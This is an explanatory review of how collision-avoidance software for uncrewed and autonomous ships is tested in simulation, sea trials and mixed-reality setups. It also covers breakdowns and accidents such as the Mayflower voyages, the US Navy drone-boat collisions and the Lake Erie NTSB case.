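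### How ColAv_GA breeds a route

ColAv_GA plans a detour of two straight legs. In *Fuzzy domain and meta-heuristic algorithm-based collision avoidance control for ships*, Fiskin, Atik and colleagues (2020) describe each detour with four numbers: when to turn away, by how many degrees, how long to hold the new course and how sharply to turn back. The program encodes these as 23 binary digits, which allows 8,388,608 different routes.

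A genetic algorithm searches the possible routes by imitating breeding. It starts with 50 random strings of digits, each encoding a route, and selects pairs as parents. In 70% of pairs, it cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the ends, so a new route might combine one parent's turning angle with the other's timing. It then flips each digit with a probability of 3%, which introduces values that neither parent had. The best route is always kept for the next generation, and the program stops after 100 generations.

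The best route is the shortest one that keeps the other ship outside a circle around own ship, called the ship domain. Fuzzy inference sets the circle's radius from eight factors, including the ship's size, the weather and the visibility. The team chose these factors after interviewing masters and officers. The officers also said they turn at a certain distance from the other ship, mostly 8 to 10 miles, so the user can set that distance in advance.

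With the distance fixed, only 17 binary digits remain. They encode 131,072 routes, few enough for a computer to check them all. The program took about 6 seconds in each of 100 runs and always gave the same answer. In the team's own comparison, two methods without a random search took 0.4 seconds or less on similar encounters.

Like MAXCMAS, the program leaves no extra clearance, because the shortest acceptable route just touches the circle.

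### Simulator and fjord, encounter by encounter

The simulator in İzmir showed a bulk carrier at 14 knots meeting a container ship at 15 knots. The fjord trials used the Telemetron, the speedboat from the NTNU trials, at 7 knots. The team first rehearsed the encounters in a simulator belonging to Maritime Robotics, the boat's owner. On the water, the Telemetron met a virtual target and, a day later, the tug *Munkholmen II*. The lengths in the table are in nautical miles and cover the two legs of the detour.

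| Encounter | Setting | First turn | Planned length | Measured length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | İzmir bridge simulator | 32° | 8.07 | 8.07 |
| Head-on | Maritime Robotics simulator | 34° | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Head-on | Fjord, virtual target | 34° | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Head-on | Fjord, real tug | 34° | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Crossing | İzmir bridge simulator | 54° | 6.60 | Not reported |
| Crossing | Fjord | 58° | 0.75 | Not reported |
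| Overtaking | İzmir bridge simulator | 14° | 15.19 | Not reported |
| Overtaking | Fjord | 32° | 1.30 | Not reported |

In the İzmir head-on encounter, the ships passed 2 miles apart, exactly the radius of the domain. This match is weak evidence because the test left out the speed ships lose when they turn, which ColAv_GA also ignores. To exclude that loss, the team paused the simulator at each turning point and placed the ship at the start of the next leg. This left two straight lines at constant speed, as the program assumes.

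In the fjord, the boat had to make the turns itself. It stayed within 3 degrees of the planned courses and covered the planned distance when avoiding the virtual target in a wind of 1.6 metres per second. When it avoided the tug in a wind of 4.2 metres per second, its detour was 0.08 miles (about 150 metres) shorter than planned. Fiskin and colleagues describe this as close to the plan and attribute the small deviations in course and speed to the wind.

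The boat's average speed was almost exactly right, but on every leg it travelled about 4 to 6 degrees to the left of the planned course. It therefore moved less far to starboard on the outward leg and came back more steeply. If it turned back at the planned time, these two effects would shorten the detour to about 0.54 miles, which would account for most of the 14% difference. A steady wind or current from the east could have caused the course errors, but Fiskin and colleagues report only the wind's speed.

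The error also affects safety. The program planned to keep the tug outside a circle of 0.15 miles (about 280 metres). If the tug held its course, steering 4 degrees too far left on the outward leg would have reduced the passing distance by roughly 25 metres, enough to bring the tug inside the circle. Fiskin and colleagues do not report the passing distance for either run in the fjord, although the manoeuvre is meant to keep that distance. Adding a margin for steering errors would be easy but would make the route slightly longer.

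For crossing and overtaking, the team lists only the routes that the program calculated, so readers cannot compare the simulator with the sea trials. In the simulator rehearsal of the crossing, the vessels came dangerously close, so the team changed the domain and the turning distance before going out on the water. The first turn in the simulator's overtaking plan is only 14 degrees, which another crew might not notice. The program permits turns as small as 5 degrees, and the search for the shortest route favours small ones.

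### Differences that the trials could not reveal

Fiskin and colleagues measured how course, speed and length differed from the plan, but only once with each kind of target. The wind and the target both changed between the two days, so the cause of the shorter detour is partly a guess. The program calculated the route from starting positions and speeds that the team supplied, so an error in detecting the tug could not have affected the route. The method also assumes that the target holds its course, and there is little need to recalculate when a crew follows an agreed plan.

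The final sea stage of MAXCMAS was meant to include detection. The moving target was to be an inflatable boat in a controlled part of the harbour, fitted with a radar reflector, which makes a small boat much easier to detect. Such a trial cannot show whether the software would miss an inflatable without a reflector, or how a skipper unaware of the experiment would react to an uncrewed boat.

Both projects also used different vessels in the simulator and at sea. Salter's simulated vessels were a 35.5-metre ferry and a 215-metre bulk carrier. The ferry needs roughly five of its own lengths for an emergency turn of 90 degrees. At full speed, it covers that distance in 16 seconds, while the bulk carrier takes 2 minutes and 10 seconds to cover five of its own lengths. The ARCIMS and the Telemetron are much smaller, so neither could show whether the simulator accurately reproduced a large ship's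 response. Testing that would require repeating the simulated encounters with the software aboard a large ship.

Neither project's published results include a sea trial equivalent to the crewed simulator bridges. Mariners could react freely in the simulator, whereas a real target's crew has to be more careful. A test could combine the two by having a mariner on a simulated bridge steer a virtual target while the real boat avoids it on the water. The simulator would have to receive the boat's movements, and the boat the mariner's response, without much delay. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* finds that earlier methods mostly used real data only as the starting point for a simulation, and calls for data to flow in both directions during the test.

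## Large simulation campaigns, learned guidance and standard scenarios

Most of the trials described so far covered a handful of encounters each. A computer can simulate thousands in a day, but for a long time few researchers ran simulations on that scale. Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021) reviewed ten years of new collision-avoidance algorithms and found that most researchers had tested theirs in simulation, often on a few scenarios designed by hand. Larger campaigns have since become more common, partly because some steering programs now learn from simulated voyages and need thousands of them.

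### Learning to steer by trial and error

In the systems described so far, people wrote the procedure that chooses a manoeuvre. In reinforcement learning, they instead write a reward, a formula that awards points for good results and deducts them for bad ones. The software then tries actions in a simulator and gradually finds a policy that earns many points. The policy is usually a neural network that turns observations into steering commands.

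Proximal policy optimisation, a common training method, compares the points that followed each action with the points the software predicted. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the gain from changing these probabilities in one round, so that a few lucky voyages do not overturn what the software has learned.

For *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues trained a policy this way on a simulated supply ship. The policy observes the ship's speed ahead and sideways, its rate of turn, its distance from the planned path and two measures of how far its heading is off. It also observes its surroundings, which the software divides into sectors. For each sector, it receives the velocity of the nearest moving vessel and a "closeness" value,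 calculated from the distance d that the ship could travel in that direction before something blocked it:

c = 1 − log(d + 1) / log(S + 1)

S is the sensor range, 1,500 metres. Closeness rises from 0.37 to 0.67 when d shrinks from 100 metres to 10, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 when d shrinks from 600 to 510. The policy therefore gets the most detail about what is near. It outputs the forward thrust and the turning force.

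The reward gives points for moving quickly along the path and staying close to it. It deducts points for approaching land, for taking time and, most directly, for colliding. For each vessel in range there is a further deduction in proportion to a risk index:

risk = 0.3 √(u_DCPA × u_TCPA) + 0.2 u_bearing + 0.3 u_distance + 0.2 u_approach

The index is never below zero. Its first term is large only if the vessels will soon pass close to each other. For example, u_DCPA is 1 if they will pass within 320 metres and falls to 0 at 1,500 metres.

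The bearing term, u_bearing, favours the starboard turn that Rule 14 requires. It is 1 when the other vessel is dead ahead. If own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard, putting the other vessel 60 degrees off the port bow, u_bearing drops to 0.20. The same turn to port reduces it only to 0.79. In crossings, the approach term makes the penalty smaller for passing behind a vessel than for passing ahead of it, because the term is positive when the other vessel is heading towards own ship and negative when it is heading away.

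Larsen and colleagues added the approach term because the other terms did not do enough to stop the ship from crossing ahead. They also had to give bearing and distance more weight than the literature suggested. Designers still choose the numbers, as they did in the fjord programs, but they must retrain the policy to see the effect of a change. Nobody can look up why a neural network made a particular turn, as an engineer could with the Lisbon group's fuzzy rules.

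### A hundred successes in each of three encounters

In the training area, circles represented land, and the other vessels sailed in straight lines. After about 4,000 voyages, the ship steered by the policy almost never collided. Larsen and colleagues then ran 100 tests each of a head-on encounter, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port, varying the angles by up to 5 degrees. The policy behaved correctly in all 300 tests.

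They warned that this did not guarantee the same behaviour in more complex scenes. Even for these simple encounters, 100 successes out of 100 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 3%. The sea was calm, and the policy received the exact velocities of other vessels, which the Telemetron's radar could not provide. If two vessels were in the same sector, the policy received only the nearer one's velocity.

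The team also tested the policy in simulations of three areas near Trondheim, using real coastlines and recorded AIS traffic. They show examples of successful voyages but give no success rate. The recorded ships followed their original tracks, so they could not react to the ship the policy was steering.

Later results in more difficult surroundings have been less impressive. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) presents a new simulator, in which a policy steered a simulated milliAmpere ferry. The ferry reached its goal in 57.2% of 250 unfamiliar voyages and collided in the other 42.8%. The reward may partly explain the collisions, because it gave 500 points for reaching the goal and deducted only 100 for a collision. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, rushing to the goal would earn points on average even with an 80% chance of collision.

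*JaxNaviSim* (2026) describes tests of a learned policy that steered every vessel at once in dense simulated traffic. Further training with two reinforcement learning methods raised the rate at which vessels reached their goals by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, but collision rates hardly changed. Adding a component called PAR reduced collision rates by more than 90%, to between 1.1% and 3.4%. In one region, PAR prevented 98% of collisions with anchored vessels and 76% of those with moving vessels, which are harder to predict.

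### Learned guidance on real water

Few learned policies have had to avoid real ships. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe one that did, steering a 17-ton uncrewed boat at 10 knots. They believe this was the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of that size.

Their policy chooses among 18 headings, about 20 degrees apart. Before each choice, a separate program removes the headings that would soon lead to a collision if all vessels kept their velocities. This program can look as few as five control steps ahead. On the boat, which received one command per second, that would cover only 26 metres, so the policy has to avoid most collisions itself, with the program as a last resort.

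Two features prepared the policy for use at sea. First, it receives a series of recent observations instead of only the latest one, so it can infer how the boat is responding to its commands and to the current. Second, the simulator varied the current between voyages and added small errors to the sensor readings and commands. This technique, called domain randomisation, keeps a policy from relying on details that are true only in the simulator.

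In simulation, the policy reached its goal without a collision in 93% of voyages along a coast and 90% of voyages into a port. A policy whose reward included the COLREGs did so in 83% and 77%. These percentages are consistent with 30 voyages per setting, so the differences would be three voyages on the coast and four in the port.

At sea, the coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual copies of those in the simulator, while AIS supplied the positions of real vessels nearby. An operator on board could take over at any time. The team also tried two reduced versions of the policy. The one trained without randomisation made the boat swing from side to side, and the one without past observations could not control the boat and collided, presumably with virtual obstacles.

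Cui and colleagues describe the full version's voyages as smooth and free of collisions, but do not report how many there were, how close the boat came to real vessels or whether the operator intervened. The trial is good evidence that a policy trained only in simulation can steer a heavy boat, but little evidence of how well the policy avoids traffic. The published reward and safety check also treat port and starboard alike, so the policy was not trained to follow the COLREGs, and another crew could not have known which way the boat would turn.

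Other learned policies have been given simpler tasks on the water, none of which requires giving way to another crew. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) describes policies trained in a simulator that was adjusted until it reproduced a real boat's recorded movements. These policies held the boat in position and followed a path on a river. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025) covers field tests of learned control on a small boat, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) covers a boat that collects floating waste.

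### Fifty-five standard encounters

These different programs would be easier to compare if they all faced the same encounters. In 1987 the Japanese researcher Imazu proposed 22 traffic situations with up to three target vessels, which many researchers still use. In *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this set. The starting positions and speeds are fixed, although a small change in either can completely alter what a program does. When there are several target vessels, they also all reach own ship at the same point and moment, which is unlikely at sea.

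Pedersen and colleagues work for DNV, a classification society, meaning an organisation that certifies ships. They propose a set of 55 situations, based on past traffic, interviews with navigators and a study of how the COLREGs interact. It is built from five basic encounters:

| Encounter | Direction of the target vessel | Target's speed relative to own ship's | Time until they meet | Own ship's duty |
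|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 2° to starboard | 1.2 | 15 minutes | Turn to starboard |
| Crossing from starboard | 20° to starboard | 0.8 | 12 minutes | Give way |
| Crossing from port | 30° to port | 0.6 | 17 minutes | Stand on |
| Overtaking | 15° to starboard | 0.5 | 14 minutes | Give way |
| Being overtaken | 165° to port | 1.6 | 19 minutes | Stand on |

These five encounter types give 5 single encounters, 15 combinations of two and 35 combinations of three, allowing repeats, for a total of 55. The angles, speeds and times vary between combinations, so the target vessels do not all arrive at once.

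Some combinations give own ship conflicting duties. In one, it must give way to a vessel arriving from starboard in 19 minutes and stand on for another arriving from port in 16. As with MIT's compliance scores, the evaluator has to decide which manoeuvres count as correct.

Pedersen and colleagues intend the set for "pre-screening", a quick check that the basic functions work. If a program fails in any situation, its developers must fix it and rerun the whole set. Passing is only a first step, because the situations are public and developers can tune a program to handle just those 55. DNV therefore also published a traffic generator that varies the angles, speeds and meeting times, and can add shallow water. DNV's *maritime schema* is a free file format for scenarios and results, which makes it easier to run the same encounter in different simulators.

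### VOYAGER AI and the missing scores

The Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) has been developing a test for collision-avoidance software since the late 2010s. MarineLink's *Marine Autonomy Put to the Test* reported a two-day trial of Robosys Automation's software in the North Sea on the *SeaZip 3*, a 26-metre crew boat, with two other ships as targets. In *New Joint Industry Project for Collision Avoided Testbed* (2020), MARIN concluded from that project that the industry still lacked a widely accepted test method, and invited partners to develop one.

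MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes the Autonomy Testbed, a simulator with a set of scenarios and performance measures. Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and COMMIT, the Dutch defence ministry's procurement organisation, commissioned it, and a year and a half of work had produced a first version by May 2026. MARIN chose the scenarios with the help of experienced seafarers and AIS data from two very different sea areas. It sees the testbed as a step towards certification.

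MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported that Robosys's current program had been run through all 55 DNV scenarios at MARIN. The tests also covered dense traffic based on AIS data, fishing vessels, waters near the shore, random encounters and cases written by experts. This was much broader testing than in any of the sea trials described so far.

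The article says that MARIN obtained scores for safe, predictable and COLREGs-compliant decisions, but it does not give the scores or mention a pass mark. It also leaves out the passing distances, the number of collisions or near misses, and which of the 55 scenarios the program failed, if any. The headline says "validates", but the text says the testbed will be able to validate such systems only "once mature".

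MARIN, not Robosys, assessed the results, but the two had worked together on the testing method. Flaherty describes in *AI boosts collision tests* how MARIN connected its Dolphin simulator to Robosys's software, an earlier version of which it had already used as a reference. So Robosys probably knew the test environment better than a competitor would.

### Treating shallow water as traffic

A ship may run aground while avoiding a collision. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues handle both dangers in one calculation in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (March 2026). They work at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, another classification society.

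Their method uses velocity obstacles. For each target vessel, the program finds all the velocities that would take own ship into a collision if the target kept its course and speed. It draws a straight line along the edge of this set, on the side the COLREGs require, and allows only velocities beyond the line. It then chooses the remaining velocity closest to the planned one. To account for sensor errors, it can enlarge the forbidden set by the largest expected error in the target's position and velocity.

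Shallow areas have irregular shapes, which would slow the calculation. The program therefore covers each one with a few circles and treats them like stationary vessels. In two examples, four circles covered the shallows but also took in nearby safe water equal to about 30% of their area. A finer grid reduced this to about 25%. That loss hardly matters in open water, but in a narrow channel it could block the only safe route.

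Patil and colleagues report two simulated encounters in which own ship and the targets all moved at 10 metres per second. Own ship stayed at least 552 metres from a head-on vessel, and at least 597 metres away when a second vessel crossed from starboard. It did not run aground in either encounter. Both distances are about a third of the mile that the Nautical Institute suggests for restricted waters.

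The program chose a velocity 10,000 times in each run, and each choice took less than 6 milliseconds, which shows that it is fast enough for a real ship. However, the test covered only two encounters, and the published settings do not include any sensor errors. If no velocity is allowed, the program orders the ship to stop, but a large ship needs time to stop and may drift into shallow water in the meantime.

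### Thousands of runs and what they assume

The strongest argument for simulation is that dangerous encounters are rare. Pedersen and colleagues expect sea trials and the first months of service to reveal the common failures, but others might appear only after 10, 100 or 1,000 years of operation. A team would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails in fewer than one in 10,000, and the Telemetron's trial in October 2017 had only seven encounters.

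Simulation also puts nobody in danger and lets developers repeat every test after a software update, which may fix one fault and introduce another. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, add that ships are often built individually. Experience with one ship therefore applies less to the next than it would with mass-produced cars.

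Researchers used simulation to find out how good a ship's sensors need to be. The guidance was a simplified version of scenario-based model predictive control, the method that steered the Telemetron past two vessels at once. They added random errors to the target's position and ran each encounter 1,000 times at each level of error, which let them measure effects too small for a sea trial to detect. In a crossing, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres with perfect information to about 330 metres once the typical error reached 8 metres. In a head-on encounter, it fell from 374 metres to about 365, and only with larger errors.

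Even with perfect sensor information, own ship in the simulations also made about seven course changes of more than 10 degrees in each crossing, whereas Rule 8 calls for one clear manoeuvre. Løvoll and colleagues suspect a weakness in the guidance.

The simulated sensor errors were simpler than real ones. They only scattered the target's measured position around the true one, whereas the radar in the Trondheimsfjord showed one tug as two vessels and lost track of a ferry as it turned. Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base the simulated errors on measurements from real sensors. A program that did well in all their runs could still fail when a target disappears from the radar.

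The other large assumption concerns how the target vessel will behave. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, show how much depends on this assumption. They developed a program that steers simulated ships by the COLREGs, to provide realistic traffic for testing other software, and ran it through 4,049 scenarios.

| Other vessel | Scenarios | Collisions, container ship | Collisions, tanker |
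|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 2,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Does not react | 2,000 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Follows a track recorded at sea | 49 | 0% | 0% |

The first two sets use the same starting positions, so the difference in results comes from the other vessel's behaviour. There were no collisions when the other vessel obeyed the rules, but when it stopped reacting, the container ship had 56 and the tanker 82. In every collision, the program was steering the stand-on vessel. The program holds its course as the rules require but has no emergency manoeuvre, so it never takes the last-minute action that Rule 17 demands.

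The absence of collisions in the 49 scenarios from recorded tracks is still compatible with a collision rate of almost 6%, which is higher than either rate in the second row. Krasowski and colleagues found only these 49 critical encounters in a month of traffic data from the US coast, which again shows how rarely real traffic produces a useful test.

### A real boat among simulated ships

Mixed-reality testing removes some of these assumptions by putting a real vessel into simulated traffic. Researchers have used virtual targets since the Lisbon lake tests, but these targets usually follow a fixed plan. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel of the German Aerospace Center let the real and simulated vessels react to each other.

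Sensors on the test boat *Sally* continually update a copy of the boat inside the simulator, which simulated ships can detect and avoid. The simulator sends the simulated ships' positions to the boat's software as radar tracks and AIS messages. The sensor data took about 0.27 seconds to reach the simulator, and the copy was usually within half a metre of the boat's true position. The simulator ran on board because a link to shore would have added delay.

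The team tested the collision avoidance of an unnamed track control system that they describe as market-ready. In a head-on encounter with a simulated ship that held her course, the *Sally* began to turn away and then tried to return to her route too soon. This put her back on a collision course, and she turned a full circle. The team stopped the run early because the boat was nearing port structures, which the system could not avoid.

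In the next test, the simulated ship turned to starboard as Rule 14 requires. The *Sally* did worse, switching between avoiding the ship and returning to her route, and turned two full circles before the ship had passed. The team also reports turn rates of up to 350 degrees per second, almost a full circle every second. This figure probably comes from the compass reading jumping between 359 degrees and 0, but the recorded tracks clearly show the circles.

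These runs revealed a serious fault in a product that was ready for sale, without endangering another crew, but there were too few of them to show how often the system fails. They did not test detection, and neither did earlier tests with virtual targets. The simulated ship's behaviour was still assumed. It responded to the *Sally* by making the turn in the rulebook, whereas a human crew watching a boat go round in circles might have stopped or turned the other way.

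## Breakdowns and collisions in longer operation

The *Sally* turned circles because of a fault in how she chose her course, and most of the trials so far set out to test course selection. Other things have gone wrong when small uncrewed boats have sailed for weeks or in groups. Generators broke down, a boat under tow started its own engine, and a pleasure boat ran over a research craft that had no means of avoiding it.

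### The Mayflower's first attempt

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship is a 15-metre trimaran that ProMare, a non-profit marine research organisation, built with IBM to cross the Atlantic with nobody on board. Solar panels charge its battery, and a generator starts automatically to top it up. A program called the AI Captain navigates the ship.

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship left Plymouth, England, on 15 June 2021, bound for Plymouth, Massachusetts. According to IBM's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship* (2021), it covered 450 nautical miles at an average of 7 knots before losing power on the evening of 17 June. The team on shore concluded that the generator needed repair by hand and ordered the ship back. It sailed for another 30 hours, until its speed fell to about 3 knots, and then loitered to save power for communication and video. A support boat reached it on 19 June and began towing it.

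The metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust had fractured. That left only the solar panels, which could not supply enough power in bad weather.

This was a machinery failure, which a simulation of encounters with other ships could not have predicted, because the engine normally works in such a simulation. A simulation could show how a sudden loss of speed affects an encounter. Suppose own ship is heading north at 7 knots and will pass 0.9 miles from a ship crossing from port at 14 knots. If a fault cuts own ship's speed to 3 knots a quarter of an hour before the other ship reaches her path, the two will collide unless one of them acts. Own ship can still avoid the collision by stopping, but only if her software detects the loss of speed. The other crew had expected to pass safely and may take some minutes to notice the change.

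### Across the Atlantic by way of the Azores

The Mayflower set out again on 27 April 2022, this time for Virginia and then Washington. New Atlas' *Mayflower autonomous ship successfully crosses the Atlantic* (2022) gives the planned duration as three weeks, but the ship took nearly six weeks to reach Halifax, Canada.

| Date | Fault | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2021 | Coupling between generator and exhaust fractured | Ordered her back and towed her home |
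| 6 May 2022 | Generator trouble, which ProMare traced to a failed switch | Diverted her to Horta in the Azores for repairs |
| 28–30 May 2022 | Fault in the circuit that charges the generator's starter batteries | Switched to the backup navigation computer, diverted her to Halifax and arranged a tow |

The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship to Resume Trip After Brief Problem* (2022) reported that ProMare described the failed switch as not essential for autonomous operation. A team member still had to fly to the Azores to repair it. On a crewed ship, an engineer might have fixed such a fault without leaving the route. The team later chose Halifax because it was closer than any U.S. port, according to Press Herald's *Autonomous Mayflower reaches American shores in Canada* (2022).

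A diving company's vessel brought the Mayflower Autonomous Ship in for the last 186 miles. ProMare nevertheless called her "the first self-directed autonomous ship to cross the Atlantic Ocean" in an announcement published in The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Completes Atlantic Crossing in Canada* (2022). The software navigated her for long stretches of open sea, but people chose both ports of refuge and kept her running.

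The tow also meant that the software did not navigate the approach to Halifax, where the ship would probably have met more traffic than in mid-ocean. On 30 June the ship also ended its onward trip to Plymouth, Massachusetts, under tow. An escort boat met it off the coast, and US Coast Guard rules for crewless vessels required it to be towed into the harbour, as WBUR's *Crewless robotic Mayflower ship reaches Plymouth Rock* (2022) explains.

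### What the AI Captain did

The people behind the project distinguished the boat's breakdowns from the performance of its software. After the first attempt, project director Brett Phaneuf told Fortune (2021) that "our boat broke—but not the A.I. part". After the second, Rob High of IBM told CBS News that the autonomous system had worked "perfectly, flawlessly".

The published evidence is limited. In its 2021 account, IBM credits the AI Captain with identifying and avoiding hazards, but doesn't describe the hazards, say how many ships the vessel met or give passing distances. A ship can also spend weeks in mid-ocean with few encounters, so a long voyage may test collision avoidance less than an afternoon in the Trondheimsfjord does.

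The team also updated the control software while the ship was at sea during the 2021 recovery, and upgraded much of the rest before the second attempt. Correcting a program from shore is useful, but the miles sailed before an update are weaker evidence of how the new version will perform.

The switch to the backup navigation computer on 30 May is also hard to reconcile with "flawlessly". ProMare's statement, in The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts After Second Mechanical Failure* (2022), mentions the switch directly after the charging fault but doesn't connect the two. The same outlet's later report says that power problems forced the vessel onto backup systems. If so, the main computer may have been sound but short of power. The AI Captain's decisions could then have been faultless, but a ship also needs its navigation computer to stay on.

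### Two accidents off California

The United States Navy wants drone boats that can move in swarms, unlike the Mayflower, which sailed alone. Two accidents disrupted the Navy's tests in the summer of 2025.

On the afternoon of 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the uncrewed boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added new procedures.

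The spokesperson did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement. Wherever the command came from, nothing prevented it from starting a boat that was under tow. A safe towing procedure would have to prevent this, and a simulation of encounters between free-moving vessels would not test whether it does.

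The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August that one boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had each built one of the boats. The Maritime Executive used the video to identify the stalled boat as Saronic's Corsair and the one that hit it as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft.

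Reuters' only source for the causes was an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The two are separate because one company may build a boat while another writes the software that commands it. The software sends orders to the boat's control system, which has to carry them out and report back. If communication between them fails, each needs a rule for what to do next.

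Collision-avoidance software commonly stops the ship when it finds no safe manoeuvre, as the MAXCMAS software and Patil and colleagues' velocity-obstacle program both do. This is often reasonable for a boat alone in open water, but in a group, a stopped boat becomes an obstacle to the boats behind it. The public accounts don't show whether the July boat stalled because of such a rule.

The reports also do not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. BlackSea's craft can operate autonomously or by remote control, and neither report says which mode the moving boat was in. If its guidance software was steering and had the stalled boat's position, the software failed in nearly the simplest possible encounter, and a simulation should have revealed the fault. If its sensors missed the stalled boat, or a person was steering, a simulation that supplies perfect positions to the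 guidance software would not have revealed the problem. To find a breakdown between the two companies' software, engineers would have to connect the real systems and deliberately interrupt the messages between them.

The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. The Pentagon unit that had acquired technology for the tests indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the boats' autonomous software. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software caused either accident. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Four people told Reuters that the Navy office in charge of buying drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks.

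When boats share software, the same fault can stop many of them at once, a hazard that a trial with one boat cannot show. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that retells a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025. The boats, which relied on Anduril's Lattice software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them dead in the water near other vessels. Crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them in. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The chance of several boats failing together may therefore be far higher than single-boat trials suggest. Simulated encounters would reveal this risk only if they ran the same command software and reproduced whatever made the boats reject their inputs.

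### A research boat that others could not see

The Navy has published little about its accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released much fuller findings on a collision on Lake Erie. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat ran into an uncrewed NOAA research craft about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) says the craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 less than 5 metres long, was on a mission to collect water samples. It jammed in the other boat's starboard propeller pod, and the two had to be towed ashore together. One person suffered a minor injury, and the research craft was a total loss.

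In *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, Schuler (2026) reports that investigators found the craft was holding its station automatically, returning to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away. It could not assess traffic or take avoiding action. A remote pilot on shore was responsible for both, but the NTSB judged the pilot's monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions.

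Other crews had little chance of making up for this. Only about a foot of the hull showed above the water, and investigators thought the radar and AIS equipment typical of local pleasure boats unlikely to detect it. The vessel also had no means of sounding a warning. From 300 metres away, a foot of hull looks about as tall as a one-millimetre mark seen from a metre away. A boat at 20 knots covers that distance in half a minute, and a remote pilot who checked the screen every two minutes could miss its approach from a kilometre away.

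Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. The NTSB concluded that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring had in effect left the research craft without a proper lookout. Sensing and procedure therefore failed, while the guidance system worked as designed, but its design did not include collision avoidance.

The craft had no avoidance software for a standard simulation to test. A simulation might also have hidden the visibility problem, because simulated target vessels are usually either given own ship's exact position or programmed to ignore it. Vessels that ignore own ship are closer to what happened on Lake Erie. A boat that nobody can see will often be the stand-on vessel facing a crew that does not react, as in the collisions that Krasowski and colleagues simulated. Holding course in the expectation that others will give way is therefore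 especially risky for such a boat.

The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to develop national standards for the detectability, collision avoidance and safe navigation of uncrewed vessels, and to write them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to test its craft against the kinds of traffic they are likely to meet, and to match the remote monitoring to what each craft can do by itself. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see and detect.

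### A sinking in a wind farm, and a capsize

A year later, a similar-sized craft, the 4.58-metre uncrewed boat X18, sank after a collision in the Greater Gabbard wind farm off England. According to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the X18 was on an underwater survey on 19 September 2025 when the *Iceni Legend*, a 22.4-metre vessel carrying personnel to a turbine, collided with it. The *Iceni Legend* took in water through her damaged port bow but returned to port without help.

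By September 2026 the MAIB had completed its investigation but had not published a cause. It had examined the conditions on the day, the regulations for uncrewed vessels, and whether the two vessels could see and contact each other. Until the final report appears, nobody outside the investigation can know whether sensing, guidance, communication or procedure failed, or whether a simulation would have helped.

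*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes a similar accident near a wind farm. CHIRP does not name the vessels, so this may be the same collision. The crewed vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection, and those on board did not see the low-lying uncrewed boat. Simulators can reproduce glare on a bridge window, but a simulation that exchanges only positions and speeds omits it.

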